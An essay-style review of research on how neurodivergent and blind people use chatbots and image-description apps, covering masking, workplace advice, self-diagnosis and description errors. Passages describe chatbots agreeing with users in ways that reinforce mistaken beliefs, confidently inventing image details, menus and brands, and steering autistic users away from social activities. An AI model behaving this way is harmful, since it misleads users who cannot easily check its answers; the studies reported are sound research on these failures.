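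Kai, who has frequent brain fog and has had bad experiences with doctors, asks GPT about strange symptoms and gets possible causes and suggested treatments, including medication. GPT also explains the unfamiliar terms in a journal article Kai has found. This is much easier than reading a hundred search results, especially for somebody whose first language isn't English. But Kai's case is more worrying than Liam's, because Liam had a lawyer to ring, while Kai uses the chatbot partly to avoid the people who could check its answers. Another author said that if they can't trust the information, they might as well ask a friend who believes every conspiracy theory.

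### Whether helping people conform is access

One non-white author described a trade-off between gaining access and erasing their cultural and linguistic identity, and asked, "is this really access"? The question matters beyond this study because many of the uses in the diaries amount to helping a neurodivergent person appear less neurodivergent.

The argument that using AI is a form of access is based on what people need to get done. In the BBC's *'The chatbot has transformed my life'*, Ms Brackley, who has dyslexia, ADHD and autism, compares AI to a crutch and asks why anyone who has difficulty walking would refuse one. She also values being able to hand over a difficulty without explaining it to another person.

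In one diary account, Sam (not the Sam of 2023), a student with social anxiety and chronic illness, expects a doctor to dismiss their symptoms. They rehearse the appointment with GPT playing the doctor and learn which medical terms to use. The doctor takes Sam seriously and arranges care. Doctors should listen to patients who don't know the medical terms, but Sam needed treatment and couldn't wait for that to change.

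Unlike a crutch, which lets other people see that they should hold the door, a polished email hides the writer's difficulty, so the recipient has no reason to expect anything different next time. *Chasing Shadows* (2026) adds that most people manage the impression they make to some extent, but neurodivergent people rarely have much choice about masking. If so, choosing a tool for masking is weak evidence that someone wants to mask. *I Am Human, Just Like You* describes how its author came to value their own neurodivergence by letting go of the need to meet society's expectations, which is hard to do while using a chatbot to rewrite one's messages to meet them.

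Glazko and colleagues accept much of both arguments. They think the most successful uses leave the person in control of when and how they get help, unlike much earlier technology for ADHD and autism, which tried to train people out of their traits. They knew the risks and judged them less threatening than the penalties for failing to conform. They therefore argue that researchers should improve the tools and leave decisions about using them to neurodivergent people. But they also conclude that chatbots put the burden of adapting on the user and reinforce the expectations that made adapting necessary.

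These positions are compatible, since a tool can help Sam this week without making the clinic any better. The harder disagreement is over whether making it easier to conform slows down change in clinics, universities and workplaces. That is a factual question, but diaries can't settle it because nobody studied the doctors, professors and employers. Making it easier to conform could even speed up change, if people who get into these institutions with a chatbot's help later change the rules.

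Participants also disagree about what counts as a person's own voice. Unlike Isaiah, who lost the voice he had, Sanya felt that he had gained one. Sanya, an immigrant who grew up with a blunter way of speaking, has trouble expressing emotion and sometimes doesn't know what he is feeling. When he was at risk of losing his plant collection, he used GPT to help write an emotional post asking for help, and it got a lot of support. He said that GPT sometimes picks words that "better describe my insides".

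Glazko and colleagues report that this loss fell mainly on the non-white authors. Two white authors described learning from generative AI, but their accounts were about clarity rather than hiding who they were. One noticed that the AI badly garbled an unclear sentence, which forced them to work out what they meant. A non-white author objected that people "shouldn't have to" write extra prompts to get text that represents them. This accessibility tax falls on the people whose English is furthest from the chatbot's default.

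The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper doesn't report how many of the eight authors are white, and the interview quotations about losing a cultural identity all come from one person, although Isaiah's story merges seven reflections. Race is also hard to separate from dialect, first language and immigration. Authors from all backgrounds liked the help with expressing emotion, so the kind of help requested may matter as much as the person's background. Newer models may be better at imitating a writer's style from a few samples, which would reduce Isaiah's revisions, but the professor would presumably still expect standard academic English.

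### Interviews with 23 other users

Eight computer scientists who co-wrote a paper could easily share habits and opinions that other neurodivergent people don't. In *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots* (Giri, Brady and Marathe, 2026), a separate team interviewed 23 neurodivergent adults for about 50 minutes each. They recruited participants through university mailing lists in the Midwestern United States and neurodivergence forums on Reddit. Most participants had ADHD or were autistic, often with other conditions, and they mainly used ChatGPT.

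The main uses closely match those in the diaries. Participants summarised long texts and lectures when their working memory failed, broke overwhelming tasks into steps, drafted emails and sought emotional support. They also described uses that the diaries did not, asking for a summary of an emotionally charged message to avoid being overwhelmed by it and having a chatbot act as a counsellor in a dispute between two people. Eight of the 23 used chatbots as a substitute for human contact, in some cases to avoid burdening friends, as Alex did. The agreement carries more weight because the two teams share no members.

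Twelve of the 23 participants in Giri and colleagues' study described AI as a tool for masking, which suggests that the diarists' unease about conforming isn't limited to academics who have read disability theory. Not all 12 necessarily used AI to mask or regretted doing so. Even if the participants had been chosen at random, the true share who see AI this way could be anywhere from under a third to nearly three quarters.

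Some interview participants had more practical worries than Isaiah. One said that a person who wants to mask probably shouldn't use "something that does sound robotic", and some worried that chatbot prose would reinforce the stereotype of autistic people as robotic. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of the study, quotes a participant who feared that an employer would notice the difference between a polished email and the applicant in person. Another participant agreed with Brackley, saying that using ChatGPT to write might count as masking but makes life "much easier" for people who have difficulty writing.

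The diarists took some trouble to protect their privacy, but some participants in Giri and colleagues' interviews knew the risks and disregarded them when distressed. One said, "I kind of just pretend I don't see any privacy issues". A privacy warning shown at sign-up is unlikely to help someone in that state much.

The interviewees were mostly aged 18 to 34 and comfortable with technology, and all of them used AI, so this study leaves out some of the same groups as the diaries. *Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users* suggests what both may have missed. When neurodivergent job-seekers wrote vague or emotional requests, the chatbot gave them generic advice, as if they were neurotypical. Those who understood AI well could steer it towards something more useful, much as Isaiah did with the email, but the others were often stuck with the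 advice, and some blamed themselves for the poor fit.

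## Autistic people's use of chatbots to read and write messages

Much of the help the diarists wanted was with their own wording, but autistic people also ask chatbots what someone else's message means and how to deal with the person who sent it. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) had autistic workers compare this kind of advice from GPT-4 with advice from a person.

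### GPT-4 against a disguised human

Each of the 11 participants spent 90 minutes online with the researchers and asked two chatbots about their own difficulties at work. "Paprika" was GPT-4, instructed to be brief and conversational and to keep to workplace communication. "Pepper" was a graduate student typing the replies. The researchers told participants that both were automated so that nobody would hold back for fear of offending a real person. Participants had two conversations of up to ten minutes with each, alternating between them, and rated every conversation from 1 to 7.

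Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 to the student. GPT-4 averaged 5.75 for helpfulness, compared with the student's 4.2, and 6.05 for how well it understood participants, compared with 4.75. It also scored higher for dependability and for whether participants would use it in future.

GPT-4's answers were at first longer than the student's (205 words on average, against 153) and came slightly faster, so for the last five participants the researchers delayed its answers and kept them close to the student's usual length. The gap in helpfulness ratings widened, mainly because these five rated the student 3.44, compared with 4.82 from the first six. The widening may be due to chance because the groups were so small, but length and speed don't explain the whole preference.

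The comparison is limited because all the human advice came from one student, whom participants mistook for a slow chatbot that kept asking questions. The result doesn't show that they would choose GPT-4 over an experienced mentor or a kind friend.

Five of the 11 participants said they had nowhere to turn for help with communication at work. One participant described her mother's reactions to questions about it as "50/50 dangerous", and another had stopped asking her husband because his advice was hurtful. The woman quoted in the paper's title said a chatbot would be the only thing she could trust at her workplace, because not every company is inclusive. Seven of the 11 said they would make the chatbot their main source of help.

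When asked what they liked about GPT-4, nine participants mentioned the layout, with its numbered steps and lists. Seven mentioned speed, six mentioned privacy, and four mentioned the friendly tone, which one called "awfully earnest, and I don't get that a lot". The student often asked for more details before answering, and seven participants found the extra exchanges off-putting. GPT-4 guessed at the details instead, which worried four participants, including the two who didn't prefer GPT-4. Jang and colleagues point out that most of the qualities participants liked concern how GPT-4 gave its advice rather than the advice itself.

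### What a job coach thought of the advice

Jang and colleagues then reviewed the transcripts with a counsellor and job coach who directs a job-training programme for autistic university students. She found that GPT-4 often gave the same advice she would have given. She called its suggestion to keep written records during a conflict with a supervisor "great, actually, perfect".

The coach objected to advice that sounded sensible but that an autistic person might not be able to use. GPT-4 told one participant to be approachable without explaining that most people take this to mean making eye contact and laughing at jokes, or allowing for how hard that can be. It encouraged another to embrace their unique qualities, though many autistic people have found that doing so at work causes trouble. It told a veterinary assistant facing an angry client to put the patient's well-being first, which the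 coach thought could push her to overexert herself. It also tended to assume that conversations would go well, so someone who followed its advice on asking a supervisor for accommodations would have no plan if the supervisor refused. In another example, from Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues* (2024), the chatbot told a person who wanted to make friends to walk up to people and start talking.

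The coach had no reservations about the student's replies, which participants had liked less. Her approval isn't entirely independent, since the student appears to have consulted her before the study about supporting a neurodivergent colleague. She was also the only expert the researchers asked.

Participants scored each answer minutes after reading it, when they could tell whether it was clear and kind, while the coach considered what would happen when they acted on it. Nobody followed the participants back to work to find out who was right. Participants knew their own workplaces better than the coach did, but someone who has to ask how to approach a supervisor may not notice that the answer omits the possibility that the supervisor will say no.

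Jang and colleagues see this as an old conflict between what disabled people want and what professionals think is good for them. They argue that coaches usually encourage some conformity because employers demand it, while the participants wanted something that understood their side. That conflict is real, but it explains only some of the coach's complaints. Several of her objections were that GPT-4 assumed its user was neurotypical, and autistic people make the same complaint. A chatbot that explained what "approachable" means and prepared the user for a refusal would probably please both coaches and autistic users, and current models may well do this better than GPT-4 did in 2023. The two groups would still disagree about how far autistic people should conform.

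Telling GPT-4 that the user was autistic improved its advice somewhat. When Jang and colleagues asked it how to form connections at a conference, it recommended smiling, open body language and joining group discussions. After they told it the user was autistic, it suggested smaller sessions, regular breaks, preparing conversation starters and bringing a friend. It also suggested mentioning autism to other people there, which the researchers consider highly questionable because disclosure can be risky for autistic workers.

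### Nearly 4,000 posts about ChatGPT

Social media posts can show what people do with chatbots when nobody has given them a topic, which laboratory conversations can't. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 6,013 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr, written between January 2023 and September 2025, that contained both "ChatGPT" and a word for autism. They used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove news articles, hypothetical cases and other irrelevant material, which left 3,984 posts.

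Two researchers checked the method by labelling 162 posts, and reached almost perfect agreement on which ones concerned ChatGPT and autism. This tested the posts' topic more than whether their writers were autistic. The filter let through posts about other people, such as an autistic husband, which the first author then removed by hand. Ma and colleagues don't report how many posts remained.

The first author then gave short labels, or codes, to the benefits and risks people described, and grouped them into seven themes.

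| Theme | Codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Translating tone in both directions | 86 | 36.0% of benefits |
| Getting unstuck | 58 | 24.3% of benefits |
| Recognising oneself as autistic | 50 | 20.9% of benefits |
| Calming down | 45 | 18.8% of benefits |
| Agreement that feeds false beliefs | 18 | 36.0% of risks |
| Masking done by machine | 16 | 32.0% of risks |
| Conflict with ethical convictions | 16 | 32.0% of risks |

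Like the labels in the diaries, the 239 codes for benefits and 50 for risks are not counts of people. Ma and colleagues describe the codes as unique labels in one place and as labelled excerpts in another, so the same complaint from ten people might count as one code or ten.

Because the evidence comes from online posts, the researchers also can't confirm that the writers are autistic, ask them what happened next, or be sure that a person and not a chatbot wrote each post. People with mild opinions mostly don't post. The writers are also fluent and comfortable online, so we can learn little from the posts about autistic people who don't speak or who need a lot of daily support.

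In one post, a person with "task paralysis" described typing in everything they had to do and asking ChatGPT to put it in order. Another, overwhelmed at a public swimming pool, typed a few words asking for help and reported that it worked. Several people preferred ChatGPT to friends at such moments because they didn't have to mask with it or worry about wearing it out.

Translation, the largest theme, covers both writing and reading messages. One person wanted to tell a colleague that they had asked three times in a week, had received only vague promises, and had furious users waiting. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note saying that the writer's part of the system was working and that the colleague would need to take the lead. People also paste in confusing messages and ask about sarcasm or hidden meanings. One person who suspected "subtle gaslighting" used ChatGPT to help tell reality from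 distortion. Ma and colleagues count this as a benefit, but ChatGPT has only the user's account and perhaps a few messages to go on, and an agreeable chatbot could confirm a mistaken suspicion as easily as a correct one.

### Agreeable answers and self-diagnosis

In the remaining benefit theme, some people recognised themselves in ChatGPT's literal, orderly manner, and one joked that "either ChatGPT is autistic or I am really AI". Others used it to work out whether they were autistic. One person had it write a questionnaire based on the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, and came away certain "without a shadow of a doubt". Another learned through ChatGPT that they might be autistic, and a professional diagnosed them a year later.

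Ma and colleagues also list self-diagnosis as a risk, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. One poster showed this by getting ChatGPT to say that it was itself autistic, or at least "autism-adjacent".

Some invented figures show why a chatbot's tendency to agree matters. Suppose a chatbot says yes to 95% of autistic people who ask whether they are autistic, and to 80% of non-autistic people who ask. Someone who first thought the chances were even should raise their estimate only to about 54% after a yes (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). If the chatbot said yes to only 30% of non-autistic people who ask, they should raise it to about 76%. The two answers might be worded identically, and the user has no way of knowing which kind of chatbot they are using.

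A professional confirmed one person's diagnosis, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT is a reliable test, because people whose doctors disagreed with it have less reason to post about it. Its suggestion can still give someone a good question to take to a clinician, much as Liam got a search term from a mostly wrong answer about the law. It becomes a problem when people rely on the chatbot's agreement alone, which is more likely if they can't get an assessment or expect a doctor to dismiss them.

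Ma and colleagues call this theme "reinforcing delusional thinking", and include in it feeding paranoia and obsessive medical research. They suggest that autistic users may be unable to tell emotional support from factual confirmation. The posts they quote don't support such a strong claim. None of the writers describes a delusion of their own. Two are warning other people, and one of them writes that ChatGPT "is coded to agree with you", so these two at least could tell the difference. People who hold a false belief wouldn't describe it as one, so posts are a poor way to find out how many people are affected.

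### Masking done by machine

One poster said they found ChatGPT so helpful for communication that they used it more and more, until they couldn't send an email without asking it what to say. Eventually they felt that algorithms were "interacting with people through me", which they called "the ultimate masking".

This reliance grows because the polished messages work. Each one that is well received suggests to the person that the unpolished version would have failed, so they have less and less reason to risk sending their own words. Isaiah, in the diaries, noticed that a message didn't sound like him and kept revising it, whereas the poster could no longer do without the chatbot's version. Ma and colleagues warn that skills may decline in such cases, but their warning, like the diarists' similar fears, rests on self-reports.

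Using a chatbot could well make masking less exhausting but increase the loss of identity. Some posters describe relief at handing over the effort of watching every word. But a chatbot could also make the disguise better and easier to keep up all day, which could worsen the feeling that nobody knows the real person. Whether a chatbot helps overall may depend on which part of masking does the harm. None of these studies measured exhaustion or loss of identity.

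Autistic people are also suspected of using a chatbot when they haven't. Jang and colleagues reproduce an email exchange in which the recipient complains that a message lacks warmth and asks to deal with a human instead of an AI. The sender replies, "It's not an AI. I'm just Autistic." The person quoted in the title of Ma and colleagues' paper uses ChatGPT "to humanize my words" so that they sound less like an AI's. This doesn't always work, as Sam's "robotic" messages showed.

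Another approach is to help the recipient. The autism researcher Damian Milton argued that misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people goes both ways. *NeuroBridge* (2025) points out that most communication tools still require the autistic person to adapt, and the project instead uses generative AI to help neurotypical people understand autistic ways of speaking. Ma and colleagues similarly propose that a chatbot could leave a blunt sentence unchanged and add a note explaining that the directness is a sign of honesty, not aggression. The sender would have to be willing to show the note, which may reveal that they are autistic.

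The last risk in the posts is ethical. Some people felt that using ChatGPT conflicted with their sense of justice because of its environmental effects or its use of other people's work. One stopped using ChatGPT even though they accepted that it could make life easier for autistic people who struggle with interacting.

### Workarounds for neurotypical answers

Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, closely read 1,653 of the posts, comments and replies they had gathered from Reddit communities for autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia. These were written between November 2022 and January 2024. Help with communication came up in 35% of the entries they coded from autism communities but only 7% of those from ADHD communities, where people talked more about productivity. Of the autistic users' communication entries, 40% were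 about getting the tone right and 37% were about interpreting social situations. Autistic users have also tried to change how chatbots answer them.

Some users complained that ChatGPT's answers were written for neurotypical readers. One person with ADHD said the answers were "very neurotypical" and took many rounds of prompting to fix. Another blamed the training data, which mostly reflects how the majority thinks. Some autistic users were also annoyed when ChatGPT answered questions about autism with a stock reply about respectful language.

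Members of these communities share prompts and tools that work for them. One popular kind of prompt tells ChatGPT to act as a life coach and keep asking questions until it understands the user's life. An autistic member whose mind went blank when asked questions rewrote the prompt and posted the new version. A member with ADHD shared a prompt that has ChatGPT ask for the day's tasks and put the simplest first, to build momentum. Another autistic member built a customised version of ChatGPT that restates an employer's instructions plainly, either removing any hidden meaning or spelling it out. All 11 of Jang and colleagues' participants lacked similar help at work, where they struggled to get clear instructions and colleagues judged them for asking.

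These fixes take time and some skill, so they are part of the accessibility tax, but a fix that one person shares can save many others the trouble.

Complaints about neurotypical answers are rarer in the data than one might expect from later papers. Challenges of any kind came up in 7.7% of the autism entries, and neurotypical bias made up 17% of those, or just over 1% of the entries. A missing personal voice came up more than twice as often. Perhaps most users didn't mind the default answers or didn't think of them as neurotypical.

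None of the researchers on this study identifies as neurodivergent, and they paraphrased the posts to protect the writers, so the quotations aren't in the writers' exact words. The period they studied also overlaps with Ma and colleagues' by a year, and both teams searched Reddit for posts about ChatGPT and autism. Some posts may be in both collections, which makes the agreement between the two studies weaker evidence.

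### Whether naming a neurotype changes the advice

Many of the workarounds involve telling the chatbot who is asking. In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) tested the effect of this on GPT-5's chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 24 requests, covering planning, technical explanations, distress and how to seem more normal. The models answered each request under three conditions: with no background information, with a profile of a neurodivergent user, and with the profile plus explicit instructions. The instructions were to use headings and small steps, acknowledge the user's experience briefly, and not advise masking. With four profiles and two models, this produced 576 answers.

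With the profile and instructions, answers were about 22% longer and had two more headings on average, and each numbered step contained more words. The profile alone had smaller effects in the same direction. Hedging words such as "maybe" became much rarer in both conditions. Gupta and Buryi class headings, length and detailed steps as "structural" changes and tone as a "surface" one, and they conclude that the models change the structure of their answers as well as the tone.

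This conclusion is too generous. Most readers would consider headings part of presentation, and the models had been specifically instructed to use them. The profiles also listed the user's preferred format and level of detail, so the models may have been responding to those preferences rather than to the word "autistic". Nobody compared what the steps recommended, so it is unclear whether the longer steps contained better advice.

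Two models scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how far it encouraged masking, or conforming to others' expectations. The profile alone barely changed the average score for Claude (0.56 to 0.58) or GPT (0.78 to 0.76), but adding the instructions cut the scores to 0.31 and 0.50. The paper gives slightly lower figures for the instructed answers elsewhere, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. In one request, a person whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" wants to force themselves to act more normal. Claude and GPT both coached the person on how to do this when they didn't have the instructions, but with the instructions they questioned the aim and offered ways to work out what the boss meant.

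So a user who wants different advice has to ask for it, and many people don't know to ask. It is unclear whether the new advice is better, because no neurodivergent person rated any of the answers, and a worker whose job depends on picking up on social cues might have wanted the coaching. The ratings from the models used as judges also differed too much to measure condescension or stereotyping. Gupta and Buryi take this as a sign that such faults are rare in these models, but ratings this inconsistent can't establish that.

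A much larger experiment, however, suggests that the word "autistic" can change the substance of advice. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six models, each a choice between two courses of action. When a tired user asked whether to join colleagues for drinks or something similar, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 15.5% of the time, compared with 74.4% when the user also mentioned being autistic. On average across the six models, mentioning autism made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. Most of the models also became more likely to advise against going on a date or confronting someone.

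These models are older than the ones Gupta and Buryi tested, and newer ones may react less strongly. But the two results are compatible even if newer models react just as strongly. Gupta and Buryi's judges were looking only for advice to hide one's traits, so an answer that steers an autistic user away from every party could get a perfect score.

Wohn and colleagues showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about whether this caution was good advice. One woman was furious at an answer that discouraged asking somebody out, and thought such advice could do real harm. Another was glad of the caution because she didn't want a chatbot pushing her into burnout. Some also judged the models less harshly once they had read the reasons given. One participant had assumed from the bar charts that the reasoning was condescending, and was surprised that the model explained the same recommendation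 in terms of the autistic person's comfort.

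## Blind people's use of chatbots and image descriptions

Blind people often ask about things they can't see for themselves, so the answers can be harder for them to check than a chatbot's advice is for an autistic person, who can compare it with their own experience. An app described the pattern on a raincoat belonging to Daisy, who is totally blind, as hearts and stars, when it was clouds and raindrops.

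Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed Daisy and 18 other blind people in early 2024. The names are pseudonyms for individual participants, unlike Mia, who is a composite. The researchers chose only people who had used generative AI in the previous four months. All of them regularly used Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app that uses GPT-4 to describe photographs and answer questions about them, and all but one had used ChatGPT. Eleven had programming experience and several worked in accessibility, so they probably understood the tools better than most blind users. Participants shared their screens and screen reader audio so the researchers could follow what they did.

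### Writing, searching and describing pictures

Participants used chatbots for many of the same tasks as sighted people, such as drafting emails and CVs, looking up products and asking for ideas. But some of these uses were more useful to a blind person. Writing software is often hard to use without sight, which makes screen reader users more likely to make spelling and formatting mistakes, so participants valued chatbots' proofreading. Bella used a chatbot to plan tactile activities for her blind daughter's birthday party. Henry had never found anyone with the time or patience to teach him programming, and said he had learned more from ChatGPT in a year than in the previous 20.

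Almost every participant liked Be My AI's descriptions, which were longer and more orderly than the sentence or two a sighted person usually offers. Gina had come to rely on them because many sighted people don't know how to describe things to a blind person. She and Julia also pasted the descriptions into ChatGPT and had it write social media posts, so any mistake in a description would carry over into the post.

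Accessibility faults made the chatbots harder to operate. ChatGPT's buttons for copying, regenerating and rating an answer had no text labels, so a screen reader couldn't announce what they did. The interface also didn't mark where one answer ended and the next began, or signal when an answer was finished. Some participants found that they could move between messages with their screen reader's shortcut for jumping to the next picture, because each message had a small icon beside it. Kevin gave up reading answers in the app and copied each one into a notepad instead. Developers can easily fix faults like these and may have done so since, but in 2024 working around them took up some of the time that the chatbot saved.

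### How participants thought chatbots worked

Because of the missing labels, many participants didn't know that ChatGPT had a button for rating answers, so they typed their feedback in the chat. When Ethan, Bella and Carla asked for information related to blindness, ChatGPT or Copilot said it was sorry that they were blind. Carla typed corrections in the hope that the chatbot would learn from them.

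Most participants believed that a chatbot searches the internet. Ethan called ChatGPT "Google search on steroids". Some who believed this were using ChatGPT 3.5, which couldn't search. Others imagined an enormous database. Sara, who called ChatGPT "the king of knowledge", reasoned that if it didn't have an answer, there was no point looking anywhere else. Only four participants described a chatbot as a program that predicts likely words, and all four had either a programming background or a partner who worked in technology.

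Someone who thinks a chatbot retrieves stored facts will expect its answers to be correct or out of date, but not made up. Most participants in Adnin and Das's study thought chatbots were best at answering factual questions, which the researchers call a misconception. One participant, Portia, saw no need to check an answer that cited a source.

Sighted users hold many of the same beliefs, and the belief that chatbots work like search engines has become more accurate now that chatbots routinely search the web. It is still a poor guide to how they describe images, because the web has no description of what is on Daisy's raincoat.

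### Errors caught and errors missed

During the interviews, participants tried Be My AI on a photograph of a man walking a dog. It described a man with a white cane in his left hand, a lead in his right, and a guide dog that appeared to be a Rottweiler. The cane was actually in his right hand and the lead in his left, and the dog wore no harness or other sign of being a guide dog.

Ruby, Sara and Ethan doubted the breed, because Rottweilers don't usually work as guide dogs. Ethan asked Be My AI whether it was sure and got a confident reply. When he then told it to prove that the dog was a guide dog, it replied that it had assumed so because of the cane.

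Participants could question the breed because they knew something about guide dogs, but they couldn't know in advance which hand a stranger's cane was in, so they had no reason to question the swapped hands. Sara wrongly guessed that the picture had been flipped when it was uploaded. When a description was wrong, every participant first suspected the photograph. Ethan blamed himself for bad answers in general ("I gave it a bad prompt. It's my fault"), and people who blame themselves for a tool's mistakes have little reason to trust it less.

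Participants' estimates of ChatGPT's accuracy varied widely. Kevin and Ivan thought it was right about 90% of the time on broad points, while Adam put it at 99.999%. Adam used it five or six times a day, so he would get a wrong answer about every other day at 90% accuracy and about once in 50 years at 99.999%. Even the more sceptical participants tended to trust image descriptions, partly because the descriptions were so detailed and partly because trusting them meant not having to ask a sighted person.

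Participants agreed that it was unsafe to rely entirely on AI for medical, health or financial decisions, such as which medicine to take or whether food was past its date. They were also careful with professional work and anything public. Julia checked an image description with someone sighted before posting it for other blind people to use. Johnson and colleagues' summary that blind people avoid generative AI for high-risk decisions is slightly too strong, since Daisy, for example, used a chatbot to organise her symptoms before seeing a doctor.

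These rules are hard to follow when the important facts are also the hardest to check. An expiry date matters more than a raincoat, but a blind person alone in the kitchen may be unable to check either. Adnin and Das found that people also considered how believable an answer sounded, and the detail in Be My AI's descriptions made them very convincing.

### Everyday tasks and live video

For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people who used Be My AI, ten blind and four with low vision. They also collected 50 of its descriptions, 22 from participants and 28 from social media. Participants used it to find dropped earbuds, match clothes, check make-up and read airport gate numbers, and one used it on walks to find out what the dog was doing.

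An accurate image description can still leave out something the user needs to know. In one of the examples from social media, a user sent Be My AI a photograph of eggs in a frying pan. It described the eggs accurately but mentioned a small piece of shell near a broken yolk only when the user asked about shell. The user had to think of that question, whereas a sighted cook might have noticed the shell without looking for it.

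Six participants had trouble getting Be My AI to help with the dials on washing machines and thermostats. One did better by asking exactly where the arrow was pointing. Be My AI could report that a photograph was blurred or cut off but not how to move the camera, which is hard to work out without sight. One woman remembered a human helper telling her to turn the lights on, and thought that an AI would just have said "dark room". Four participants had received descriptions of things that weren't there.

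Still photographs were particularly awkward for getting around. One participant estimated that stopping to take and check pictures would turn a 10-minute job into a 30-minute one. Another pointed out that hearing "stairs in front" doesn't tell her how far away the stairs are, whether they go up or down, or whether there is a railing, all of which she would learn from her cane or a guide dog.

Some participants hoped that live video would help, and ChatGPT has since added it. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), eight blind or visually impaired people tried it in everyday settings, with two researchers beside them in case it couldn't give them what they needed. Summarizing work on live video, *Finding the Signal in the Noise* reports that the feature helps with static scenes but struggles with spatial guidance, handling objects and following changing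 events. It saves people from taking repeated photographs, but it probably wouldn't have answered the questions about the stairs. Newer versions may do better.

### Why a fluent mistake is harder to catch

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues asked 26 people in September and October 2023 how they detect and challenge AI errors. Twenty-five of them were totally blind. All 26 used Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that reads text and recognises objects, and seven also used Be My AI.

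Many of the errors participants described came from software that turns a picture of text into characters. It may read "Cheetos" as "Heetos", or "dot com" as "dot corn", because an r and an n together look like an m. Participants corrected such mistakes almost without thinking. No web address ends in "dot corn", so the listener can tell that something is wrong and what it should have been.

A chatbot makes different mistakes because it generates text that is likely given both the picture and its training data. When the picture is unclear, it tends to describe something that would normally be there. One participant tried Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. The participant thought the app had identified one tequila, labeled the bottle next to it as another, and made up the brand. The brands were all plausible, so only someone who knew the bar would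 have noticed the mistake.

Older software can also make mistakes that sound plausible. For example, the Seeing AI app read "10/01" on a work document as an October 1 deadline, when the actual date was January 10.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether a tool's mistakes sound wrong to the user. Suppose a scanning app and a chatbot each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers. If nine in ten of the scanner's mistakes sound wrong, but only one in ten of the chatbot's do, the user misses 5 of the scanner's mistakes and 45 of the chatbot's. The chatbot would have to make only about 6 mistakes to mislead the user as rarely as the scanner, so a more accurate tool can still leave a blind person with more false beliefs.

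### Checking without sight

Touch, hearing and memory are often the quickest checks on an image description. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study can tell a can of beans from a can of corn by shaking it. Another, whose app suggested that a packet held ice pops or ice cream bars, felt the cellophane and knew it was corn on the cob. A third was sure from the fabric that a shirt was the lavender one and not light blue. These checks work well on familiar objects, but they can't confirm what a new letter says.

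Participants could check much more by asking a sighted person, and they often did so in passing. One asked the drivers who picked them up what colour their shirt was. Another doubted Be My AI's report of a vending machine in a school staff room because they had never come across one in other schools, so they asked a colleague, who confirmed it was there. People who judge descriptions by how likely they sound can therefore reject true ones as well as accept false ones.

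When no sighted person is available, people check the software's answers by asking again. Among Adnin and Das's participants, Carla repeated a question at a different time and Julia repeated it in a new chat, to see whether the answer changed. Others put the same question to both ChatGPT and Gemini. This takes little effort, but the user still doesn't know which tool is right when the two disagree, and they may both be wrong even when they agree.

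Alharbi and colleagues' participants also wanted to be able to tell an app when it was wrong and have it improve. They disagreed about confidence ratings. Some thought a low score would let them discard a bad result quickly, and others didn't want to listen to more information.

These participants sound warier than Adnin and Das's, who tended to play down the risk of invented answers. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) also found scepticism among 20 blind screen reader users, according to Johnson and colleagues. The contrast with Adnin and Das's participants may come partly from the questions. Alharbi and colleagues asked people beforehand for examples that included results they didn't trust, which would make anyone more critical. Their participants had also spent years using apps whose mistakes were easy to hear, and that experience may not prepare people for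 a chatbot's mistakes.

### Forums and chatbots for computer problems

Blind people also need help using computers, since most instructions assume the reader can see the screen. Many turn to online forums where other blind people answer questions about screen readers and other software. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* compares these forums with chatbots through interviews with 14 blind people aged 33 to 73 who used both. They said they went to forums first for help, but all 14 used a chatbot daily and only five used a forum daily.

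Advice on the forums had the advantage of coming from people who had solved the same problem with the same software. They often gave exact keystrokes, and other members corrected their mistakes. One participant found an apparent fix for a fault in JAWS, a screen reader, but the next person to reply said it worked only on older versions, and another gave different steps for Windows 11.

Those corrections were useful only to someone who listened to the whole thread. A thread of 20 posts could take 25 to 30 minutes to hear, including usernames, dates, adverts and long quotes from earlier posts. Eight participants said search didn't work properly on two of the forums. Ten said the solution was usually scattered over several posts, so they had to piece it together.

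A chatbot gives one direct answer in seconds and takes follow-up questions. But it often gave instructions for sighted people, such as "click the green button", even to users who had said they were blind. It also invented menus, settings and links to tutorials. A blind person has to go through the whole screen with a screen reader to find out that a menu isn't there, which a sighted person can simply see. One participant spent a long time searching for commands that belonged to a different screen reader, one they had asked about in an earlier chat.

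When ChatGPT had no good answer, it tended to suggest resetting everything to the defaults. A reset is a nuisance for a sighted user, but it can erase the settings a blind person needs to use the computer at all. One participant refused to try it because "getting back to my setup is a whole project".

Chatbots were faster and better at putting the steps in one place, but forums were better for warnings about what might go wrong, so neither was clearly better overall. Newer models probably invent fewer menus. They can also search the forums, but a summary could easily leave out a warning in the middle of a reply.

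### Relying less on sighted people

Blind and low-vision software professionals interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) relied less on sighted colleagues and had less need to build their own accessibility tools once they had generative AI, according to *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (Sesari, Mogos and colleagues, 2026). They still had trouble using the AI tools with screen readers, and errors were harder for them to detect. Sesari and colleagues also review research in which visually impaired programmers said that GitHub Copilot gave them more control over their work but sometimes overwhelmed them with suggestions in quick succession.

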